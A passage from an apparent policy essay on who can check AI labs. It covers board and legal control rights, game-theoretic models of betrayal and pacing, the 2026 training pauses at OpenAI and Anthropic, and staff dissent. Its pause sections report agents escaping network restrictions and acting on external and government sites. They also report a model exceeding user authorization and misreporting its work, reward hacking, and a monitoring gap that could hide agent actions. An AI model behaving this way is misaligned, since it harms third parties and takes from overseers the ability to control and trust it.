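Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but the judge suggested this would be difficult, according to Fortune (2026). The appeal described two months later in International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) is in a different case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. According to University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, even if Musk's appeal went ahead, the court would probably consider only a narrow question, such as when a reasonable person should have understood that OpenAI had changed. The article also takes the case as a sign of how hard it is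 to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Musk was unusually rich, and he also owned one of OpenAI's competitors, so he had reasons to sue that had nothing to do with the charity.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

When the founders of DeepMind, a British AI laboratory, sold it to Google in 2014, they tried to secure their rights in advance by getting Google to promise to set up an ethics board to oversee the technology. Google never published the members' names, and the board reportedly met once and then lapsed.

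The founders then spent years trying to win legal independence while keeping Google's funding. They wanted a structure like that of some nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had failed and that DeepMind's leaders had told staff the month before. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

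Google had little reason to agree, because it owned DeepMind outright and was funding it. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed. The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when Google wanted to buy and they could still refuse, but they used that power to get a promise that no outsider could enforce.

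Google needed DeepMind's founders, as OpenAI had needed Altman. One of them, Demis Hassabis, now runs the merged laboratory and may have more influence over Google's AI than he would have had at an independent DeepMind. But he holds that influence without formal control rights. Alphabet can dismiss him, and his successor would not inherit his personal influence.

The sale reportedly also came with a condition that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Google's published principles ruled out AI for weapons from 2018 until February 2025, when Google removed that passage. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles.

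### A promise Anthropic could rewrite

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, committed the company to stop training more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause. It instead publishes plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk.

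Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would not help anyone for the company to stop training models while its competitors went ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It had also hoped its policy would encourage governments to adopt rules binding all developers, but by 2026 few had done so.

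This reasoning could be correct, but as in the rush-or-delay example, a leader who only wanted to win would give the same reason. Anthropic could also have predicted in 2023 that rivals would be close behind by the time pausing required a large sacrifice. If it will pause only when it is well ahead, its promise applies mainly when pausing requires little sacrifice.

Critics objected that Anthropic had given up the rule just as its models were becoming dangerous enough for the rule to matter. Chris Painter of METR, which later placed evaluators inside the company, worried that without a fixed stopping point, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. He also saw the change as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with the technology.

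Admitting that a promise will not hold has some merit. If everyone at a company knows that it can't realistically pause, the people who assess its models are under pressure to find that no pause is necessary. A weaker promise that the company means to keep may produce more honest assessments. The old policy was also less strict than it sounded, because from October 2024 it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection.

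Anthropic could make the change without asking anyone outside the company. Its executives proposed amendments, and its board approved them after consulting the trust. Nobody who had relied on the promise, including employees who had joined because of it and members of the public, could sue Anthropic for withdrawing it.

### What would count as a successful test

The outcome in most of these cases depended less on what the documents said than on who could do without whom.

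| Right or promise | What happened | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board could dismiss its chief executive | The board used the right, then reversed itself within five days | The staff had somewhere else to go, and the board had not explained itself |
| Attorneys general could oppose OpenAI's restructuring | The nonprofit kept control | OpenAI needed their consent and had a deadline |
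| A donor could sue over OpenAI's purpose | The court dismissed the claims | A time limit |
| Google promised DeepMind an ethics board | The board reportedly met once | Google owned and funded DeepMind, and no outsider could enforce the promise |
| Anthropic promised to pause without adequate safeguards | Anthropic withdrew the promise | Anthropic could amend its own policy |
| OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release | No public use of the right by early December 2026 | Undecided |

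The only clear success came from officials whom the company could neither hire nor dismiss, and who acted before it got what it wanted. This suggests that a control right is stronger if the company needs the holder's approval before it can act. A committee that must approve each launch is in a better position than one that must intervene after executives have announced a date and told investors.

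OpenAI's safety committee would pass a test of its control rights if it halted a model that Altman openly wanted to release, at a cost of billions of dollars, and the halt held. Six months later, the model would either still be unreleased or have the changes the committee demanded, and the members who voted for the halt would still have their seats. The evidence would be stronger if the committee had acted on its own experts' findings, because it would not have depended on executives to report their own failures. The halt would count even if the committee was wrong about the danger, because a control right should hold even if others never come to agree with its holder.

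A committee might also succeed without ever using its power. If executives expect it to refuse a reckless launch, they may never propose one. Outsiders would then see no refusals, just as they would if the committee approved everything. Suppose an outsider thinks the committee is equally likely to be strong or to approve everything, and that a strong one would publicly block something in 20 percent of years. After three years without a public refusal, he should lower his estimate that it is strong from 50 percent to about 34 percent. He would learn much more if the committee published a record of what the company proposed, what changes the committee requested, and which requests the company resisted.

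## Whether slower capability gains keep incentives manageable

People can act on a safety committee's published record only if they read it before the company builds something much more powerful. Slow capability gains would give them time and might also reduce the temptation to behave badly. If a project's AI systems improve in small steps, no single step is worth a betrayal, and others can see what happened and respond before the next one.

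Thomas Schelling made a general version of this argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He pointed out that two people who don't trust each other enough for one large exchange can divide it into small ones, so that neither risks much. The claim about a group building superintelligence is an inference from economists' standard model of repeated dealing. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes a related point about how slowly political institutions respond. A board that meets every few months has the same difficulty.

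### When it pays to keep faith

Suppose a leader deals with the same directors, staff and investors every month. Their cooperation gives him money, work and authority worth v a month. He could gain g by betraying them once, for example by secretly keeping a new system's best capabilities for himself. They would find out within a month and never cooperate with him again.

A payoff next month is worth only a fraction δ of the same payoff now, a payoff in two months is worth δ², and so on. If he betrays, he therefore loses vδ + vδ² + vδ³ + …, which adds up to vδ/(1 − δ). He stays loyal as long as g is no larger than that.

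With v = 1 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 9. A prize of 50 that he could take all at once would break cooperation. If the prize came in ten separate steps worth 5 each, he would resist each one, because he would gain 5 and lose 9 by betraying. He would also need much less patience, since resisting a step worth 5 takes a δ of 0.83, while resisting the single prize takes at least 0.98.

However, the steps have to be separate. If he could seize everything the project had built so far, the prize would be 5 at the first step and 10 at the second, when he would betray the others. To prevent this, other people must gain the new capability before the next step, or someone else must control it. A slow project that keeps its systems to itself can end up with as large a lead as a fast one.

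The others also have to notice a betrayal in time. If they took six months, he would keep benefiting from their cooperation until then, and the limit would fall from 9 to 5.3. At seven months it would be 4.8, so he would take a step worth 5. Whether progress is slow enough to prevent betrayal therefore depends on how quickly other people discover what a leader has done and respond.

### Last rounds and leaders nobody can remove

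Cooperation can unravel if everyone knows which step is the last. Suppose the tenth step completes the project and the leader will need nobody afterwards. He has nothing to lose at that step, so he takes the 5. The others expect this, so they will not cooperate at the tenth step however well he behaves at the ninth. He therefore has nothing to lose at the ninth step either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step.

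An uncertain ending does less damage. If the leader's dealings with the others might end in any given month for unrelated reasons, he gives the next month less weight.

| Situation | Weight on the next month | Largest gain he would resist | Does he resist a step worth 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealings continue indefinitely | 0.90 | 9.0 | Yes |
| 5 percent chance each month that they end | 0.855 | 5.9 | Yes |
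| 10 percent chance each month that they end | 0.81 | 4.3 | No |
| The next step puts him beyond removal | 0 | 0 | No |

The last row is the most serious problem for the argument. Once the leader can do without the others, they have nothing to withhold from him, and even a tiny gain is enough to tempt him. If he expects such a step, he has good reason to behave perfectly until then, because he has to be in charge when it arrives, and his record would look the same as an honest leader's.

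Small steps therefore protect against opportunism along the way, but not against someone who is waiting for the decisive step. They protect against that person only if the others use the time to make sure that no step makes anyone impossible to remove.

### How fast AI systems are improving

OpenAI first treated one of its models as High in cyber capability in February 2026. By September 1, it had rated another, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical, the next level up. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a Critical rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A company's directors might meet only a few times in the seven months between the two ratings.

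AI systems also do a growing share of the work of building AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reports Anthropic's claim that its Claude models write more than 80 percent of the code the company adds to its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025. The company also says its engineers' quarterly code output grew about eightfold over a few years. These figures are self-reported, and capability does not necessarily grow in proportion to code output. But they suggest the intervals between steps could shrink further.

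Outsiders also learn about each advance late. OpenAI released Astra on a Thursday in early September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the following Tuesday, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. Anyone who spent the weekend working out how to respond to Astra was responding to a model that OpenAI had already surpassed.

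Individual releases may still be fairly small steps. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only about a month after Astra. But the most important steps may happen inside the company, and most outside checks work on a slower schedule. The annual audits in the Illinois law, for example, don't begin until 2028.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait between training each model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. According to UA.News, Amodei wants the law to require a wait, initially about 60 to 90 days, before a company can use a much stronger model to improve its successors. He compares the waiting period to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

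A fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. A 14-day wait adds about 8 percent to a six-month model development cycle, but it would add almost 50 percent if AI shortened the cycle to one month. Still, two weeks is probably too short for outsiders to examine a new system and persuade anyone to act, unless evaluators are already working inside the company.

OpenAI has proposed a limit on capability instead of time. Companies would cap how far their systems may surpass human intelligence, and would raise the cap only after showing that their safeguards were ready for the next level. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Rivals would therefore struggle to tell whether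 one of them had broken the limit.

### What slow progress costs

Slow progress also gives a careful project more time to go wrong. Suppose investors have a 5 percent chance each year of persuading the project's leader to drop an important safeguard. The leader has an 86 percent chance of keeping the safeguard through a three-year project, but only a 46 percent chance through a fifteen-year one.

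Staff turnover has a similar effect. If 15 percent of the staff leave each year, 61 percent of the original team will remain after three years and only 9 percent after fifteen. Repeated dealing works best among people who expect to meet again and remember what they promised one another. Newcomers may not know what the leader promised their predecessors, and someone who plans to leave next month expects few further dealings with the group.

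A slowdown can also let rivals catch up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that slowed down alone for half a year could therefore lose its lead, and Armstrong and colleagues found that restraint is harder when there are more competitors. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted by Axios).

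A company can avoid this drawback if its rivals slow down as well. Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on agreements to control nuclear missiles. All the leading laboratories would have to take part, and each would need a credible way to show that it had complied, as Fudenberg and Koh's model also suggests. A court might, however, treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.

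Slowing down might cost the companies less than they suggest. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that it would help their finances, because each more capable model costs much more than the last and investors would see a clearer path to profit. But Anthropic still has to pay for the computing power it has ordered while a safety review holds up its next model. Jensen Huang disagrees with the calls to slow down. His company, Nvidia, sells equipment to AI companies and would get fewer orders if they built fewer new models.

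The case against slow progress is strongest when only one careful project slows down. Its rivals gain on it while its staff and investors grow impatient. If every project slows down, they still face years of commercial pressure, but most of the resulting mistakes are easier to repair. For example, a board can restore a safeguard that an earlier leader dropped, unless someone has used its absence to become impossible to remove.

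### The pauses of August and September

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down several times, which gives some evidence of how companies behave when caution has downsides.

OpenAI went first, saying on August 7 that it was slowing work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading laboratory committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had also paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face by the company's agents and to the early evidence about Astra.

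OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Smaller training runs and work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said that securing its research had brought "great cost and delays", and that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

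Anthropic had just taken the opposite position in public, saying on August 14 that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and had also paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models. Its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests, and one had taken unauthorized actions online in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of the training.

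OpenAI's next pause was broader but shorter. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI promised not to resume until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. It resumed on October 1, six days after announcing the pause.

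During that pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had reached the chatbot. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond what users had authorized and misreported what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there’s a trade-off". A model that gives up less easily on difficult tasks is more useful, but it may be less likely to stop at the limit of its authority.

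| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | "Great cost and delays" |
| Anthropic, August | Unauthorized actions during cyber tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and outside cyber tests | Several weeks for the training | No figure given |
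| OpenAI, September | An agent reached the internet | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Six days after the announcement | A real competitive cost, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | An October release | No new date announced in September | A delayed upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | "Very substantial" in a close race, according to Amodei |

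The November delay came at an earlier stage than the others. It applied to pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model gains its basic abilities from large amounts of data. Amodei wanted better protection against model theft and stronger evidence that the model would behave as intended. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei said would make up for some of the lost time.

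### Did the companies slow down because people were watching?

The timing of the August pauses suggests that publicity mattered. By July 5, agents in one of OpenAI's internal tests had overloaded a company system and found ways to reach the internet. OpenAI blocked a route they had used, rebuilt the system, and resumed its cyber tests. It slowed down much more after the break-in at Hugging Face became public. But the break-in also harmed another company and showed that the first repair had not been enough, which could also explain the slowdown.

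OpenAI also had reason to worry about losing staff. Several senior people in safety and ethics had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes them as competing to look attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. More than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories had signed a letter asking the government to help build a way to slow development.

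A pause is weak evidence of a company's motives when the company has many other reasons to pause. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to care about safety or only about its reputation. After a public scandal, a company that cares about safety would pause 95 percent of the time, and one that cares only about its reputation would pause 80 percent of the time. A pause should raise the outsider's estimate that the company cares about safety from 50 percent to only 54 percent. If the incident had stayed secret, the chances of a pause might be 60 and 10 percent, and a pause would raise the estimate to 86 percent. But the outsider would rarely hear about such a pause unless the company disclosed it.

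Anthropic later described two earlier cases of restraint. In February, it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April, it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and paused most new product features. These decisions came before the July incidents became public, so they are better evidence that a company can restrain itself. But they also served Anthropic's commercial interests, because customers don't want a model that cheats and Anthropic doesn't want anyone to steal its work.

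The September pause is harder to interpret. OpenAI detected the escape through its own monitoring and published the details itself. But Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the pause only hours after disclosing that other agents had acted beyond their instructions on government websites. The company may have paused training to avoid another embarrassment that autumn.

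OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without being forced to by a public scandal involving the model. The decision fits the repeated-dealing model well, because OpenAI was already selling a model almost as new and gave up only a small capability gain. A launch might have brought some extra revenue, but it risked the trust of customers whose work the model had misreported. The decision gives little idea of what OpenAI would do with a system that could put it years ahead of everyone else.

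Anthropic's delay in November is the best evidence of restraint without an incident to prompt it, but it may not have cost very much either. The company's shares rose 16 percent on the day Amodei announced it, eleven days after they began trading. The rise suggests that investors weren't very worried about a six-week delay, but it doesn't show that they welcomed it, because a broker had also recommended the shares that day and Anthropic had joined a major stock index.

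These cases give limited support to the claim about slow progress. Publicity prompted some of the pauses, which is consistent with the claim because it depends on others seeing what went wrong and responding while the leader still needs them. In August, customers, employees and future shareholders could all still hurt OpenAI. The incidents were also small enough for everyone to survive and learn from. But Hugging Face discovered the worst of them only after the damage was done, and the next failure may be less visible or more harmful.

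The companies also decided for themselves when the pauses should end. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but did not announce this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions out of the monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", which decisions like these do not provide.

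OpenAI expects to pause again, and Anthropic has said it will extend its delay beyond January if its safeguards aren't ready. If a rival has released a better model by then and customers have begun to leave, a second delay would be much stronger evidence of restraint than the first.

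## Whether staff remain a check when AI does more of the work

If a leader decides against a second delay, his staff may still be able to stop him. A leader who needs a thousand skilled people has to keep their consent, because they can refuse a task, leave, or tell outsiders what the company is doing. They have this power even if no charter mentions it, but only as long as he needs them.

Brookings' *Researchers United*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that staff have unusual power in this industry because so few people can do the work. One technologist told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. But he concedes that leaders control the budgets, and that when someone resigns, another person with similar ideas often takes the job. Staff may also use their power to protect a leader, as OpenAI's did in November 2023.

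### Why each person would rather someone else refused

Employees who refuse a task may lose a promotion or their job. Those who leave give up the shares they would have earned by staying, along with their influence over the project. Those who speak out may be sued, and other employers may be wary of hiring them. If any of them prevents a catastrophe, colleagues who did nothing benefit just as much.

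Suppose 100 engineers are preparing a dangerous launch, which cannot go ahead if at least 30 of them refuse to work on it. Each engineer gains 50 if the launch is stopped and loses 10 by refusing. If exactly 30 refuse, those 30 each gain 40 and the other 70 each gain 50. Everyone would be better off than if the launch went ahead, but each engineer would rather be one of the 70.

An engineer's refusal matters only if exactly 29 of his colleagues also refuse. If they all decide independently and are equally likely to refuse, the chance of that is at most about 9 percent. Refusing therefore brings him an average benefit of less than 5 but a loss of 10, so he keeps working. The others reason the same way, so the launch goes ahead even though none of them wanted it.

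Suppose an engineer thinks a launch is unsafe and would refuse to work on it if he knew that 29 others already had. The engineers could sign a pledge to refuse that takes effect only once 30 people have signed, so that nobody refuses in vain. A leader can prevent this without convincing them that the launch is safe, by keeping them from finding out how many of them think it's unsafe.

### Dissent in the Manhattan Project

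Some of the scientists in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States, came to doubt what they were doing. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each person to know only what his own job required. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know they were helping to make a bomb. Operators at Oak Ridge in Tennessee adjusted the machines that separated uranium without knowing what the work was for, so they could not object to its purpose. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, Robert Oppenheimer insisted on freer discussion because the work needed it.

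Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he left. He is the only scientist known to have quit the Manhattan Project on moral grounds before the bomb was ready. In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that security officers had suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and that he agreed to tell colleagues he was leaving for purely personal reasons. His departure didn't delay the bomb, and it couldn't encourage others to follow him because he kept his real reasons to himself.

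Rotblat thought that some colleagues stayed because they were curious about the science, some because they wanted to finish the war with Japan first, and some because they feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. They warned that a surprise attack would make a nuclear arms race more likely. Franck had joined the project on condition that he could put his views to senior officials when the time came, and he took the report to Washington himself. A few days later, four leading scientists, including Oppenheimer, advised the government that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war, and the plan to use the bomb didn't change.

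The physicist Leo Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman, which 70 scientists signed. It asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. Groves's office held on to the petition, and Truman probably never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. In a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory that month, only 15 percent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily. Nearly half preferred a limited military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender.

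The final version of the petition is dated July 17, the day after the first successful test. By then the army had a working bomb and could use it without the Chicago scientists, who had therefore lost most of their leverage. Their dissent had more effect after the war, when scientists could speak publicly and Congress had not yet decided who should control atomic energy. Scientists campaigned against a bill that would have given the military a large role, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge.

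AI researchers are in some ways better placed than these scientists. They can move to a competitor, while a physicist in 1944 had no rival bomb project to join and could go to prison for revealing secrets. A company also needs staff after a launch to maintain and improve its product. But the scientists held no shares that would rise in value if the bomb worked, and the president who overruled them answered to voters. The army also still needed physicists after it had the bomb, whereas a company with a superintelligence might not need researchers, because the AI could do their work.

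### The price of speaking about OpenAI

An ordinary company can make people lose money for talking, though it can't imprison them. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it and not to reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later argued against building AGI in secret, refused to sign even though he had nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

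OpenAI backed down within days of the report. It said it would not take back vested equity, and it released most former employees from their promises. It also said it had never taken anyone's vested shares, but the threat could have worked without being carried out.

Kokotajlo took the risk himself, but everyone who left OpenAI afterwards benefited. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they feared came from activities that were still legal.

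Several senior people left OpenAI's safety work around this time. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, John Schulman, who led OpenAI's alignment work, went to Anthropic in August 2024, and Lilian Weng, its safety lead, left that November. Both later joined Thinking Machines Lab. OpenAI lost people who might have objected to its decisions, and they took their experience to its competitors.

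A public resignation can have more influence. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, his warning went viral, and Amodei's essay on slowing down followed (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Amodei may have been planning it anyway, and OpenAI had already paused some training. David Robinson, who had helped lead OpenAI's safety team, also resigned, and said the White House accord "is no substitute for hard law" (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026). After leaving, both men could speak more freely but could no longer see what their former colleagues were building.

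### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI employees who report dangers. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law's protection for reports of catastrophic danger covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem in another team's system may therefore have to rely on other laws.

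Sayidali and colleagues explain that, for SB 53 to protect a safety warning, the risk must also be large enough to cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face might have struggled to show that it could cause that much harm.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would set a lower threshold for protection. It would cover people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had broken no law. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would also cover former employees and independent contractors.

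Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill with nearly the same protections. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, but it was still pending in early November. The House committee responsible for the companion bill had not begun to amend or vote on it by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Anthropic's own draft federal bill includes whistleblower protection, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

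Even a broad law would leave employees with some financial risk if they spoke out. Suppose an employee who speaks out has a 50 percent chance of losing future pay and shares worth $4 million. His expected loss is $2 million. If a law gave him a one-in-three chance of recovering everything after a dismissal, his expected loss would still be about $1.3 million. He might recover nothing because he couldn't prove why the company dismissed him. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

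### A letter that leaders could sign

On July 28, 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause. They argued that the world might need time to deal with new risks, and that each company was under pressure not to slow down alone.

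The letter had 1,134 signers at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, later put the total at 1,386, which she guessed was 8 to 10 percent of everyone working at the leading laboratories (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

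Schulman wrote beside his signature that the letter helped create "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. The 100 engineers in the earlier example lacked such common knowledge. But the signers learned only how many colleagues wanted the government to develop these tools, not how many would refuse to work on a dangerous launch.

Signing was also fairly safe, because many leaders agreed with the letter. Amodei signed, according to The Decoder, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI expressed support in a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Even so, nearly a quarter of the original signers stayed anonymous. The launch-day list, saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Some may simply value their privacy, but others probably worried about their employers.

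Another 2026 letter asked more of the companies, urging Google and OpenAI to resist pressure from the military to loosen restrictions on its use of AI. Nearly a thousand of their employees signed it, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports. Anthropic had refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement it had rejected. Employees of the two companies had good reason to act together, because if only one company's staff had objected, the other company could have taken the work.

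The response to *Pacing the Frontier* was mostly voluntary. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to coordinate a slowdown. Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing that month, but only after Coxon's resignation and further incidents, so it's hard to say how much the employees' letter contributed. The federal government's main response to the wider debate was the White House accord, which is also voluntary.

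### The researchers OpenAI fired

OpenAI fired Wang around the beginning of October, about two months after she signed, along with two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* says that security staff asked all three to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking information about the design of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Some of them had set their messages to him to disappear.

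The three had worked to preserve people's ability to read the reasoning that AI models write before they answer. Balesni wanted companies to agree not to adopt designs that hide this reasoning, and said OpenAI had authorized him to discuss the idea with Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

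OpenAI replied that the three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that it does not fire people for raising safety concerns. It also described a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had discussed in their open letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company had a leak to investigate, because the news site The Information had published an article about Astra's design on September 1. But OpenAI didn't publish evidence that would let outsiders judge whether the three were responsible.

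The firings can discourage other staff even if OpenAI's account is true. An employee who doesn't know exactly what his colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so he may avoid ones the company would allow. Korbak, who has an interest in the dispute, said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. Clear written rules on what staff may tell auditors would help regardless of whose account is true.

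Staff can also raise concerns without effect. Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this account from a letter by 20 House Democrats, who cited The New York Times. If it is accurate, the staff saw the weakness well before any outsider did but couldn't make the company fix it.

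### How much of the work Claude leads

Executives can ignore a warning more easily if they don't need the person who gives it. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff and its leader needs any 700 of them to finish a project. If AI systems take over part of the work, he needs fewer people, so more of the staff have to refuse before he must stop.

| Share of the work AI does | Staff the leader needs | Refusals needed to stop him |
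|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 301 |
| 26 percent | 518 | 483 |
| 50 percent | 350 | 651 |
| 90 percent | 70 | 931 |

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company grades its work by how much of it Claude has automated, and the 26 percent covers work that Claude leads while people supervise.

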